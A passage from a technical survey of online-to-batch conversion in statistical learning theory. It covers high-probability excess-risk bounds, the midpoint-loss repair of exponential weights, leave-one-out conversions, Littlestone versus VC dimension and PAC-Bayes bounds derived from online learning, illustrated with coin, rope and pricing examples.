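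For a Perceptron that makes at most 25 mistakes on 10,000 emails, the average error rate of its filters is at most 0.45% with probability 0.95. The basic bound gives 1.5%.

Littlestone had a bound of this kind in 1989 for a single filter. He considered the realizable case, in which some filter in the class makes no mistakes. To find a filter with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, his two-stage method needs a number of examples of order

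$$\frac{M+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here, requiring more confidence adds to the number of examples needed for learning instead of multiplying it. The older analysis of the longest-survivor rule required order $\frac M\varepsilon \ln\frac M\delta$ examples. *An Improved Online Reduction from PAC Learning to Mistake-Bounded Learning* (Gretta and Price, 2023) showed that this bound was too high. Bad filters make a mistake quickly, so they use few examples. Good filters take longer, but each has a fair chance of surviving the test, so the learner rarely goes through many of them. Order $M/\varepsilon$ examples are therefore enough unless $\delta$ is smaller than a fixed power of $1/M$, and the method only has to store one filter at a time.

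Most learners have no cap on their mistakes. *Improved risk tail bounds for on-line algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, 2005) instead uses the loss the learner suffered in the run. If the average loss was $m$, the extra term is of order $\sqrt{m/T}+1/T$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $\sqrt{1/T}$ in the basic bound. With $m = 0.01$, $\sqrt{m/T}$ is a tenth of $\sqrt{1/T}$. This hardly helps the seller, whose average loss is above 0.5 even at the best price.

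### Curved losses

Some losses have a similar advantage even when they are large. Consider forecasts of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, under squared loss, with every forecast between 0 and 1 allowed. On an outcome $y$, the forecast $q$ loses more than the best forecast $p$ by

$$r = (q-y)^2-(p-y)^2=(q-p)(q+p-2y).$$

The mean of $r$ is the excess risk, $(q-p)^2$. Since the last factor is between −2 and 2, $r^2$ is at most $4(q-p)^2$. The variance of $r$ is therefore at most four times the excess risk, so it shrinks to zero as the learner approaches the best forecast.

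Freedman's inequality, a version of Hoeffding–Azuma that uses the variance, turns this into a faster rate. Let $S$ be the sum of the excess risks over all rounds, and let the variance in each round be at most $C$ times the excess risk. Apart from a smaller term of order $\ln(1/\delta)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$S \;\le\; \mathrm{Reg}_T+\sqrt{2CS\ln(1/\delta)} \;\le\; \mathrm{Reg}_T+\frac S2+C\ln(1/\delta).$$

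Hence $S$ is at most $2\,\mathrm{Reg}_T+2C\ln(1/\delta)$, and the average excess risk falls like $1/T$ if the regret doesn't grow.

Kakade and Tewari proved such a result in 2009 for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as much as some parabola. *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning* (Mehta, 2016) extended it to bounded exp-concave losses. A loss $\ell$ is exp-concave if, for some $\alpha>0$, $e^{-\alpha\ell}$ is concave in the prediction. Squared loss on $[0,1]$ is exp-concave with $\alpha = 1/2$, and logarithmic loss with $\alpha=1$.

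Mehta also obtains high confidence from a method that has only an expectation bound, by refining an older technique. The learner runs the method on several separate batches of data. By Markov's inequality, the excess risk from one batch is more than $e$ times the expectation bound with probability at most $1/e$. With five batches, all five are this bad with probability at most $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. The learner then picks the best of the five using fresh data. This comparison has low variance, so the last step preserves the $1/T$ rate.

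Both results assume a convex comparison class and a learner that stays inside it. If the coin is nearly fair and the class contains only the forecasts 0 and 1, the two forecasts have almost the same risk, but their losses differ by 1 on every flip. The variance is then much larger than the excess risk, and the argument fails.

### A good average that hides bad runs

With a finite class, a learner can get round this problem by mixing the candidates, which makes it improper. Under exp-concave losses, exponential weights with mixed predictions has a total regret of at most $(\ln K)/\alpha$ on any sequence, however long. For two forecasters and squared loss, that is 1.39. Averaging the mixtures over a run gives the progressive mixture rule, whose expected excess risk after $n$ instances is at most

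$$\frac{\ln K}{\alpha(n+1)}.$$

Proper learners, which output a single member of the class, can't match this rate. Audibert shows that for any such learner, some problems force an expected excess risk of order $\sqrt{(\ln K)/n}$. But he also shows that the progressive mixture rule achieves its $1/n$ rate only in expectation, not with high probability.

An example makes it clear how this can happen. A coin lands heads with probability 50.5%, and there are two forecasters: one always gives heads a 100% chance and the other always gives it 0%. The first is slightly better. A mixture with weight $p$ on the first forecasts heads with probability $p$, and its excess risk over the first forecaster is

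$$(1-p)(0.01-p).$$

This is 0.01 at $p = 0$, where the mixture copies the worse forecaster, and −0.245 at $p = 1/2$, because a forecast of 50% is far better than either forecaster's.

A simpler rule than averaging is to use the weights at the end of 10,000 flips. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026) proved in *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation* that this rule also has the $1/n$ rate in expectation if the learning rate is a small enough constant, which settled an open question. With a learning rate of 1/4 and squared loss, the bound is $4(\ln K)/(n+1)$, or 0.00028 here. But in about one run in ten, tails finish more than 30 flips ahead. The weight on the better forecaster is then below 0.1%, and the excess risk is above 0.009, over 30 times the bound. The bound still holds in expectation because in a few other runs heads and tails finish almost level, so the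 forecast is close to 50% and the excess risk is close to −0.25. The average excess risk over all runs is about −0.008.

According to Høgsgaard and colleagues, Lecué and Mendelson proved in 2013 that for any learning rate above order $(\ln n)/\sqrt n$, the unaveraged rule misses the $1/n$ rate with constant probability on some problems. Høgsgaard and colleagues add in their own paper that with smaller learning rates, the rule misses that rate every time on some problems.

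Averaging over the run makes failure rarer, because the progressive mixture does badly only if the weights favour the wrong forecaster for almost the whole run. But the lead of heads over tails is a random walk with a slight upward drift, and random walks often stay on one side of zero for a long time. In roughly 1% of runs, tails lead for so long that the average weight on the better forecaster is below 0.5%. The excess risk is then about 0.005 or more, while the bound on its expectation is 0.00014. Again, the many runs with a mixed forecast offset these failures, so the average excess risk is around −0.1.

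Audibert's proof uses the same kind of random walk, with two forecasters placed symmetrically and a drift of order $\sqrt{(\ln n)/n}$. He considers runs in which the worse forecaster immediately takes a lead of order $\ln n$ and keeps it. From then on, the better forecaster's weight is at most $1/(n+1)$ in every round. With $n = 10{,}000$ flips and a learning rate of 1/2, a lead of 19 is enough for this. The final mixture is then almost identical to the worse forecaster and has an excess risk of order $\sqrt{(\ln n)/n}$.

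The probability of such a run is at least $n^{-C}$ for some constant $C$. This lower bound shrinks as $n$ grows, so the proof doesn't show that the averaged rule fails with a fixed probability. The proof does rule out a high-probability bound of order $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, which at $\delta = n^{-C}$ would limit the excess risk to order $(\ln n)/n$. Among bounds with the usual logarithmic dependence on $\delta$, the basic bound's rate of $1/\sqrt n$ is the best possible for this rule.

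Repeating the method on separate batches doesn't solve the problem either, because that approach starts with Markov's inequality, which requires that the excess risk can't be negative. According to van der Hoeven and colleagues, an earlier conversion for logistic regression was incorrect for this reason.

### The midpoint loss

Van der Hoeven and colleagues repair the averaged rule by changing the loss that the online learner sees. In round $t$, the learner has a mixed prediction $\hat f_t$. Instead of scoring each candidate $f$ on its own prediction, they score it on the midpoint between the two:

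$$\tilde\ell_t(f)=\ell\Big(\tfrac12 f(x_t)+\tfrac12\hat f_t(x_t),\;y_t\Big),$$

where $x_t$ is the input and $y_t$ the outcome. The learner runs exponential weights on these losses and averages its predictions at the end, as before.

In the coin example, when the mixture is near 0, the forecaster that always says 0 has a midpoint near 0, and the one that always says 1 has a midpoint of about 50%. If the coin is nearly fair, their midpoint losses average about 0.5 and 0.25, so the second forecaster gains weight. The reverse happens when the mixture is near 1. Because a forecaster that improves the current mixture has a lower midpoint loss, the forecast is pulled towards the middle.

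The proof relies on the curvature of the loss. For squared loss, the loss at the midpoint of $x$ and $y$ is lower than the average of the two losses by exactly $(x-y)^2/4$. Van der Hoeven and colleagues prove a similar inequality for every exp-concave loss $h$:

$$h\Big(\frac{x+y}2\Big)\le\frac{h(x)+h(y)}2-\frac{(h(x)-h(y))^2}{4\gamma},\qquad \gamma=4\max\Big\{m,\frac1\alpha\Big\},$$

where $m$ is the largest possible difference between two losses. Now let $r_t$ be the difference between the learner's loss and that of a fixed candidate in round $t$. Rearranging the inequality and summing over the rounds gives

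$$\sum_{t=1}^T r_t \;\le\; 2R_T-\frac1{2\gamma}\sum_{t=1}^T r_t^2,$$

where $R_T$ is a bound on the regret under the midpoint loss. Moving from losses to risks costs a variance term, as with Freedman's inequality. With the right choice of constants, that term is also $\frac1{2\gamma}\sum r_t^2$, so the two cancel. What remains is their theorem: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(\bar f_T)-L(f)\;\le\;\frac{2R_T+2\gamma\ln(1/\delta)}T,$$

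where $\bar f_T$ is the average prediction and $f$ is any fixed candidate. Exponential weights with equal starting weights achieves $R_T\le(\ln K)/\alpha$.

This argument works for improper learners and finite classes because it doesn't require the variance to be small compared with the excess risk. For two forecasters under squared loss, $\gamma$ is 8. At 99% confidence, the bound after 10,000 instances is 0.0076, while the basic bound for the ordinary mixture is 0.030. After a million instances, they are 0.000076 and 0.0030.

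The paper applies the theorem to linear and logistic regression, among other problems. *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation* (2026) gives the version for estimating a probability density from a finite list of candidates. The learner multiplies each candidate's weight by the average of the densities that the candidate and the current mixture gave to the new data point. Bayes' rule uses only the candidate's density.

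### Random sequences with unknown distributions

The Bayesian learner, who acts on a distribution $Q$ while the sequence comes from $P$, faces a related difficulty. The bound of $\sqrt{2D(P\|Q)/T}$ on her average regret holds only in expectation, and since regret can be negative, it doesn't limit how bad a single run can be. Frey and colleagues prove that for losses in $[0,1]$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, her average regret is below

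$$2\sqrt{\frac{D(P\|Q)}{\delta\,T}}+2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}T}.$$

The first term comes from adding Markov's inequality to the proof of the expectation bound. The divergences $d_t$ between the two forecasts have an expected sum of $D(P\|Q)$, so with probability at least $1-\delta/2$ their sum is at most $2D(P\|Q)/\delta$. The second term comes from a martingale inequality.

The factor $1/\sqrt\delta$ is much worse than the usual logarithm, but Frey and colleagues prove that no bound of this form can replace it with a smaller power of $1/\delta$. For example, suppose 1% of runs start with a siren, after which a coin lands heads 55% of the time. In all other runs the coin is fair. $Q$ is correct except that it gives heads a probability of 50% even after a siren, and the learner breaks ties by guessing tails. Over 10,000 flips, $D(P\|Q)$ is only about 0.5, because $Q$ is wrong in only 1%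 of runs, and the bound on expected regret is 0.01. But in the runs with a siren, the average regret is about 0.10, which exceeds that bound by a factor of $1/\sqrt{0.01} = 10$.

In their conference slides, Frey and colleagues suggest that extra assumptions might allow a logarithmic dependence. One assumption that suffices is that $Q$ is a mixture in which the true source has a weight of $w$. $P$ can then never give a sequence more than $1/w$ times the probability that $Q$ gives it, which excludes the siren example. Let $h_t^2=\sum_z(\sqrt{P_t(z)}-\sqrt{Q_t(z)})^2$ be the squared Hellinger distance between the two forecasts in round $t$. The mean of $\sqrt{Q_t/P_t}$ under $P$ is $1-h_t^2/2$, so the exponential argument for rare mistakes applies again and shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

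$$\sum_{t=1}^T h_t^2\;\le\;\ln\frac1w+2\ln\frac1\delta.$$

The expected regret in a round is at most $2h_t$. For the seller who spreads her weight over 100 possible shares of high-value buyers, this bounds the average regret by about 0.10 with probability 0.95, including the martingale term, compared with 0.25 from the general bound.

### From leave-one-out error to high probability

Some of the best learners for classification have no useful regret bound but have a small leave-one-out error on every data set. The one-inclusion graph algorithm is the standard example. In the realizable case, it makes at most $d$ leave-one-out mistakes on any sample, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. By exchangeability, the algorithm's expected error after $n$ examples is at most $d/(n+1)$.

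This doesn't guarantee a low error in a single run. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022) traces the concern to Lunts and Brailovsky, who in 1967 gave an example with a small leave-one-out error but a large variance in the true error. Vapnik and Chervonenkis later asked whether the algorithms people use in practice avoid this problem. Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the one-inclusion algorithm always does, but some versions of it have a high-probability bound no better than the one from Markov's inequality.

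Aden-Ali and colleagues restore the guarantee by treating the learner as an online one. They train it on the first $t$ examples for every $t$ from $n/4$ to $n-1$ and combine the resulting predictors. If the learner ignores the order of its training data and has a total leave-one-out loss of at most $M_n$ on every realizable sample, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average risk of these predictors is at most

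$$4.82\;\frac{M_n+\ln(2/\delta)}n.$$

For classification, a majority vote of the predictors has at most twice this error. With $d = 10$ and 10,000 examples, the vote misclassifies at most 1.5% of new cases with 99% confidence. For the same values, Markov's inequality gives a bound of 10%.

Leaving out the first quarter of the run removes a factor of $\ln n$ from the total expected error. A predictor trained on $t$ examples has an expected error of about $d/t$, and these errors add up to about $d\ln n$ over the whole run, but only about $d\ln 4$ from $n/4$ onwards.

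The proof uses one martingale that runs backwards and another that runs forwards. Suppose we know which $m$ examples came first, but not their order. Each of them is equally likely to have been the last of the $m$, and the predictor trained on the other $m-1$ doesn't depend on their order. So the expected loss on the last one is the total leave-one-out loss on these $m$ examples divided by $m$, which is at most $M_n/m$. Applying a martingale inequality backwards from the end of the run shows that the sum of the losses stays close to the sum of these expectations. The forward martingale then links the losses to the risks, as in the basic bound.

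Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, extended the method to the agnostic case, in which even the best classifier in the class makes mistakes. Their leave-one-out rule builds on a simple idea: hide a random half of the labels, including the one to predict, and use the classifier that best fits the rest. If $L^*$ is the lowest risk in the class, their final classifier satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

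$$L(\hat h)-L^*\;\le\;C\left(\sqrt{\frac{L^*(d+\ln(1/\delta))}n}+\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}n\right).$$

This bound matches known lower bounds up to the constant, for every value of $L^*$. The method uses a cut-off for the averaged vote, chosen on separate data, because a majority vote can double the risk. Doubling is harmless when $L^*$ is zero but not when it is 10%. The constant $C$ in the paper is 700 million, so the bound is uninformative for samples of ordinary size.

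The newest leave-one-out result doesn't yet have a high-probability version. Gao and Qian (2026), in *A Minimax Optimal Leave One Out Bound for Bounded Losses*, consider $K$ experts who predict numbers, and a learner who must choose one of the experts' values for each hidden case. If the best expert's average loss on the sample is $r$ and no loss exceeds $B$, the excess leave-one-out loss is at most of order

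$$\sqrt{\frac{Br\ln K}n}+\frac{B\ln K}n,$$

and no rule can improve on this order. The original proof came from three of OpenAI's GPT-6 models. The bound holds on every fixed sample, so for i.i.d. data it gives a guarantee in expectation. It covers some losses that aren't convex, such as absolute error with a cap, but the loss must depend only on the distance between prediction and outcome, which excludes the seller's.

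## What is lost by going through an online guarantee?

The conversion theorem requires a bound on expected regret for i.i.d. instances. People usually take this bound from a theorem about all sequences, some of which are much harder than random data. The resulting guarantee for a fresh instance can be far weaker than it could be for i.i.d. data, or there may be no guarantee at all.

### A threshold that an adversary can hide

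Suppose a factory makes ropes that all have the same unknown strength $a$, between 0 and 1 tonne. A rope holds a load $x$ if $x \le a$ and breaks otherwise. An instance is a load and its outcome, a predictor is a guess at the strength, and the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction.

An adversary who doesn't commit to a strength in advance can make a deterministic learner fail in every round. The first load is 1/2. If the learner predicts that the rope will hold, the rope breaks and the next load is 1/4. If the learner predicts a break, the rope holds and the next load is 3/4. Each round halves the interval that can still contain $a$. After 50 rounds, the interval is less than $10^{-15}$ wide and the learner has made 50 mistakes. Any strength inside the interval fits all 50 outcomes, so the best fixed predictor makes no mistakes and the regret equals the number of rounds. A randomised learner still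 makes mistakes in half the rounds on average, because the adversary can choose each outcome by flipping a coin. The average regret then stays at 1/2, which gives a bound on excess risk no better than guessing would achieve.

Random loads make the same problem easy. Take the heaviest load that held as the estimate of $a$. The estimate is never too high, so it can only be wrong about loads between itself and $a$. Now consider the range of loads just below $a$ that has a probability of $\varepsilon$. If even one of the $n$ training loads falls in this range, the error is at most $\varepsilon$. The chance that none does is $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$, so

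$$n \ge \frac1\varepsilon \ln\frac1\delta$$

examples are enough for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an error of 1% and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 300 examples. For $\delta = 0.001$, it is 691.

The conversion theorem does not cause this difference. A learner that uses the heaviest-load rule online makes a mistake in round $t$ only if load $t$ holds and is heavier than every earlier load that held. When the loads are i.i.d., this has probability at most $1/t$ by exchangeability. The expected number of mistakes in 10,000 rounds is therefore at most 9.8, and the theorem gives an expected error of at most 0.1% for a random round. But this mistake bound depends on the loads being random, and no bound for arbitrary sequences could replace it.

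Rounding worked for the seller because a slightly lower price costs her very little. But lowering the estimated strength even slightly causes a full mistake on every load in the gap, and the adversary can make every load fall in that gap.

### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

Two measures of a class of predictors capture this difference. One is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For the ropes it is only 1, because no rope breaks under the lighter of two loads but holds the heavier one.

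The online counterpart is the Littlestone dimension, which Littlestone introduced in 1988. *Agnostic Online Learning*, by Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, extended it to data that no predictor fits perfectly. In a binary tree with an instance at each branching point and one branch for each label, the next instance can depend on the earlier labels. The Littlestone dimension is the greatest depth of such a tree in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some member of the class. The adversary's halving strategy gives such a tree of any depth, so the ropes have infinite Littlestone dimension.

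If the strength must be a whole number of kilograms from 0 to 1,023, the dimension is 10, because halving 1,024 candidates ten times leaves one. In general, it is at least the VC dimension and at most $\log_2 K$ for $K$ candidates.

When some member of the class fits all the data, the Littlestone dimension equals the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case. For each possible label, that learner finds the members that would still fit the data if the label were correct. It predicts the label whose remaining members have the larger dimension, so every mistake lowers the dimension by at least 1.

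If no member fits the data, a class with Littlestone dimension $L$ still has a learner with expected regret of at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\,\min\{\ln K,\; L\ln T\}},$$

and no learner can do better than order $\sqrt{LT}$. For i.i.d. data, the excess risk depends on the VC dimension instead. A class with a small VC dimension and an infinite Littlestone dimension is therefore easy to learn from random examples but has no useful online guarantee.

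### Blum's separation

An online learner fails on the ropes because their strength can be any real number. There are only finitely many predictors on $n$-bit inputs, so a learner with unlimited computing power can use the halving algorithm, which predicts by a majority vote of all candidates that have been right so far. Every mistake eliminates at least half of them. A class with VC dimension $d$ has at most about $2^{nd}$ members on such inputs, so the learner makes at most about $nd$ mistakes. Any class that is learnable from a polynomial number of random examples is therefore also learnable online with a polynomial number of mistakes. But the halving algorithm may have to keep track of $2^{nd}$ candidates.

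In *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain* (1994), Blum showed that efficient learners can't always close this gap. He assumed, as much of cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert (one-way functions). He constructed a class that a polynomial-time learner can learn from random examples, but on which every polynomial-time online learner makes more than polynomially many mistakes in the worst case.

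His construction uses an exponentially long list of labeled strings. Given one string, it is easy to compute any later string and its label, however far down the list, but hard to compute the label of the string itself or of an earlier one. An adversary who presents the list backwards therefore makes an efficient learner wrong nearly half the time. A learner with random examples keeps the earliest string it has seen and uses it to predict the labels of all later ones. With $m$ examples, the strings before that one have an expected total probability of only about $1/(m+1)$. The argument for the ropes applies again, so 300 examples are enough for an error of 1% with 95% confidence.

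To build the list, Blum starts with a secret random seed at the top of a binary tree. A pseudorandom generator turns the seed into two more, one for each branch, and so on down the tree. The seeds at the bottom determine the labels. The string for a position includes the seed of the right-hand branch wherever the path to that position turns left. Someone with these seeds can compute everything further to the right but learns nothing useful about the rest.

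### An extra logarithm

In other problems, online-to-batch conversion works but gives a slower rate. Suppose a learner estimates the probabilities of $d$ categories from $T$ independent draws. Under logarithmic loss, its excess risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated distributions.

On arbitrary sequences, the best possible regret is about $\frac{d-1}{2}\ln T$, as van der Hoeven and colleagues recount. The conversion turns this into an excess risk of $\frac{(d-1)\ln T}{2T}$. But Laplace's rule, which adds 1 to every count, has an expected excess risk of at most $\frac{d-1}{T}$ when applied to the whole sample, and a more complicated estimator achieves about $\frac{d-1}{2T}$. For 10,000 flips of a coin ($d=2$), the three values are 0.00046, 0.00010 and 0.00005.

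The logarithm comes from including the early rounds, as with the leave-one-out predictors of Aden-Ali and colleagues. A good forecast based on about $t$ draws has an excess risk of about $\frac{d-1}{2t}$, and these risks add up to about $\frac{d-1}{2}\ln T$ over $T$ rounds.

Suffix averaging, also called tail averaging, discards the early predictors and averages the rest. If the excess risk in round $t$ of the coin example is $1/(2t)$, the average over the last 5,000 rounds is 0.00007, which no longer includes a logarithmic factor. *Settling the Burn-in Gap* (2026) dates the technique for stochastic gradient descent to 2012 and mentions a version for language models that averages recent checkpoints.

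A regret bound for the whole run doesn't justify discarding the first half, since all of the regret could have occurred in the second half. Van der Hoeven and colleagues therefore restart exponential weights at the midpoint, with starting weights based on the first half of the data. For logarithmic loss, the regret against a distribution $Q$ over candidates is at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_1)$, where $P_1$ is the starting weights. If the starting weights are spread over the whole range, this bound is about $\frac12\ln T$ per parameter, as in Clarke and Barron's result, because $Q$ has to be concentrated in a range of width about $1/\sqrt T$. If the first half of the data has already narrowed the range to about $\sqrt{2/T}$, the bound is only a constant.

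Combining this with their midpoint loss, they prove that for $T > 4d$, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the excess risk is at most

$$\frac{22d+28\ln T\,\ln(1/\delta)}{T}.$$

The logarithm no longer multiplies $d$, which improves the rate. But the constants are so large that $22d$ is smaller than $\frac{d-1}{2}\ln T$ only if $T$ is above roughly $10^{19}$, so the bound is no smaller for realistic sample sizes.

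### Logistic regression

The same logarithm appears in logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from $d$ features. Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids*, analyse exponential weights with Gaussian starting weights. If the inputs have length at most $R$ and the comparison class contains all parameter vectors of length at most $B$, the regret after $n$ rounds is at most

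$$\frac d2\ln\Big(1+\frac{R^2B^2n}{4d}\Big)+\frac12.$$

With $d=10$, $R=1$, $B=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, this is about 51, or 0.0051 per round. The conversion keeps the factor $\ln n$. Di Gennaro and colleagues point out that a batch method by Mourtada and Gaïffas, which combines just two logistic regressions, avoids this factor and has excess risk of order $d/n$. But the batch bound grows polynomially with other parameters such as $B$, and the online bound grows only logarithmically with $B$. Which bound is better depends on the problem, and it is an open question whether any method has the best dependence on all the parameters.

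The logarithm disappears without suffix averaging when some linear rule classifies all the data correctly with a margin of $\gamma$. For large enough $B$, the total loss of exponential weights is then at most $(d-1)\ln(2R/\gamma)$ plus a term of order $\ln d$, regardless of the number of rounds, so the average loss falls like $1/n$. For random Gaussian inputs, though, the guaranteed margin shrinks like $1/n$, so the logarithm returns.

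The online method also requires a lot of computation. Di Gennaro and colleagues reduce the worst-case running time from order $B^{18}n^{37}$ to order $B^3n^5$, up to logarithmic factors, but for 10,000 examples $n^5$ is still $10^{20}$. Their experiments use a faster version whose running time grows like $n^2$, but that version has no proof that its regret stays optimal.

### Problems that stay fixed as the data grow

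The rates so far are for the worst problem at each sample size. If the problem stays fixed while the sample grows, averaging over a run can lose even more. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) studies this under squared loss for a finite list of predictors. Empirical risk minimisation, which picks the predictor with the lowest loss on the whole sample, has zero excess risk except with a probability that falls exponentially in $n$. Averages over an online run don't reach an exponential rate, even if they leave out a fixed number of early rounds.

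Suppose one forecaster always predicts 1, another always predicts 0, and the outcome is always 1. Empirical risk minimisation picks the correct forecaster after one outcome. Exponential weights starts with a forecast of 0.5 and soon gets very close to 1, but the average still includes its first few forecasts. With a learning rate of 1/2, the average of the first 100 forecasts is 0.984. Its excess risk is 0.00027 and falls only like $1/T^2$ in the run length $T$. Discarding the first half of the run would make the excess risk fall exponentially in this example.

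Empirical risk minimisation has the opposite weakness, because as a proper learner it can't match the worst-case rate of the best mixtures. Høgsgaard and colleagues show that Q-aggregation, a batch method that mixes the candidates, achieves both the exponential rate and the best worst-case rate for finite lists. For infinite lists, they prove that a trade-off is unavoidable.

### Lower bounds carry over in one direction

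The conversion also helps prove that online problems are hard. If every way of learning from $T$ i.i.d. instances has an expected excess risk of at least $r$ on some distribution, then every online learner has an expected regret of at least $rT$ on some sequence, since otherwise converting it would give a better batch learner. For example, Audibert's lower bound for proper learners implies that an online learner that follows a single forecaster out of $K$ in each round can't guarantee a regret below order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ under squared loss.

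A problem can have a good one-shot guarantee without having a good online one. In the rope example, every online learner has a regret of at least $T/2$ on some sequence of loads, but 300 random loads are enough to get the error down to 1%.

Estimating a rough function gives a less extreme example. Let the unknown function have $d$ inputs and smoothness $s$, where larger $s$ means smoother. For $s<d/2$, *High-Probability Minimax Adaptive Estimation in Besov Spaces via Online-to-Batch* (2026) compares the best average regret, which falls like $T^{-s/d}$, with the best excess risk from i.i.d. data, which falls like $T^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. With four inputs and $s=1$, these rates are $T^{-1/4}$ and $T^{-1/3}$. Ignoring constants, a batch method needs a million examples to reach an excess risk of 0.01, and the standard conversion needs 100 million. The paper obtains the batch rate from an online algorithm,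 but only with an analysis that goes beyond the standard conversion.

### Predictors that no online learner produced

The conversion applies only to predictors from an online run, or to averages and selections of them. It doesn't cover a neural network trained with many passes over its data, or a price that the seller chooses by comparing total revenue over all her buyers. A learner with low regret also has to compete with every member of the comparison class, which can be impossible or take too much computation when the class is large.

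Lugosi and Neu (2023), in *Online-to-PAC Conversions*, use online learning in a way that avoids both problems. They start with any learning algorithm, which turns the training data $z_1,\dots,z_n$ into a predictor $\hat h$, and bound its generalization gap. This is the risk of $\hat h$ minus its average loss on the training data, so a large gap means overfitting. Their proof imagines an online player in what they call the generalization game. Each round has three steps:

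1. The player picks a distribution $P_t$ over predictors.
2. The next training instance $z_t$ determines the cost $c_t(h)=\ell(h,z_t)-L(h)$ of every predictor $h$.
3. The player pays the average cost under $P_t$ and sees $z_t$.

The cost is how much worse a predictor does on $z_t$ than on an average instance. The player may even know the instance distribution, but it can't predict $z_t$, so its expected cost is zero whatever it does. Now compare the player with someone who plays $\hat h$ in every round. The total cost of $\hat h$ is exactly $-n$ times its generalization gap. If $M_n$ is the player's average cost and $\mathrm{Reg}_n(\hat h)$ is its regret against $\hat h$, then

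$$L(\hat h)-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\ell(\hat h,z_t)=\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_n(\hat h)}{n}-M_n.$$

An algorithm overfits when its predictor does much better on the training data than on new data. In the game, that predictor has a very low total cost, so the player has high regret against it. If some player has low regret, the gap between training and true performance must therefore be small, up to random fluctuation in $M_n$. This holds even though $\hat h$ depends on all the data, because regret bounds hold against a competitor chosen with hindsight. Nobody has to run the player's algorithm, since the proof only needs it to exist.

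As in the basic high-probability bound, the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality limits the luck, $-M_n$. For losses between 0 and 1, it is at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Whether this holds depends on the player and the data but not on the learning algorithm, so the resulting bound holds for all algorithms at once. Lugosi and Neu also give a version for unbounded losses with bounded mean square.

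### From exponential weights to PAC-Bayes

Suppose the player uses exponential weights with starting weights $P_1$ and learning rate $\eta$. The learning algorithm may randomise its output, so let $Q$ be the distribution of $\hat h$ given the training data. The costs in a round lie between −1 and 1, so the player's regret against $Q$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_1)/\eta+\eta n/2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average generalization gap under $Q$ is therefore at most

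$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_1)}{\eta n}+\frac\eta2+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is a PAC-Bayes bound, which holds simultaneously for every distribution over predictors and depends on how far that distribution is from weights fixed before seeing the data. Lugosi and Neu recover McAllester's classic bound this way. Other online algorithms give new bounds, including some that shrink faster when the training loss is zero.

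The seller can now post the price with the highest total revenue over all 10,000 buyers. With equal starting weights on 100 prices, the divergence is $\ln 100$ for any single price. With probability 0.95, at the best learning rate, her average loss on a new buyer is at most 0.043 above her average loss in training.

If the seller sees every buyer's value and has only 100 prices to compare, a simpler argument gives her a better guarantee than the online route. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each price separately lowers 0.043 to 0.020. With an allowance for chance variation in the benchmark, the same argument bounds the excess risk of her chosen price by 0.039 with probability 0.99. The price from a random round had no useful bound at that confidence level.

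PAC-Bayes bounds are more useful for infinite classes, but the divergence is infinite if the starting weights are spread over a continuum and the algorithm outputs a single point. If the starting weights are uniform, spreading the output evenly over 1% of the range reduces the divergence to $\ln 100$. Lugosi and Neu also replace the divergence with a distance that stays finite for single points, but this requires conditions on how smooth the loss is.

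A small generalization gap means good predictions only if the training loss is also low. A seller who always posts 1.00 has no gap if nobody ever pays that price, but she sells nothing. Lugosi and Neu argue that the gap is the right target for large neural networks, which often fit their training data almost perfectly.

### Between random and adversarial data

Another way to avoid the losses is to prove regret bounds against a weaker adversary. The conversion theorem still applies as long as this adversary can produce i.i.d. data.

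Ben-David and colleagues let the adversary choose the instances but not the errors in the labels. Suppose a faulty sensor reports the wrong outcome for a quarter of the ropes, at random. With 1,024 possible strengths, the learner's expected number of mistakes about the true outcomes is at most 52, no matter how many rounds there are. The sensor makes about 2,500 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. Making the errors random doesn't help if the strength can be any real number, because the adversary can still choose ever closer loads.

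In hybrid online learning, the instances' features are i.i.d. and the adversary chooses only the labels. In the rope example, the loads are then random, so the adversary can't use the halving strategy. If the learner knew all $T$ loads in advance, a case that Wu and colleagues call fixed design, it would need to distinguish only $T+1$ groups of strengths, since two strengths with no load between them make identical predictions. Hedge with one strength from each group would then have regret at most $\sqrt{T\ln(T+1)/2}$, or 0.021 per round for $T = 10{,}000$. In the hybrid setting the learner doesn't know the future loads, but the past loads are a good substitute because they come from the same distribution. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient Hybrid Online Learning with Constrained Adversaries*, credit Lazaric and Munos with a regret bound of order $\sqrt{dT\ln T}$ for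 classes with VC dimension $d$. The conversion turns this bound into a guarantee for i.i.d. data, even when the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

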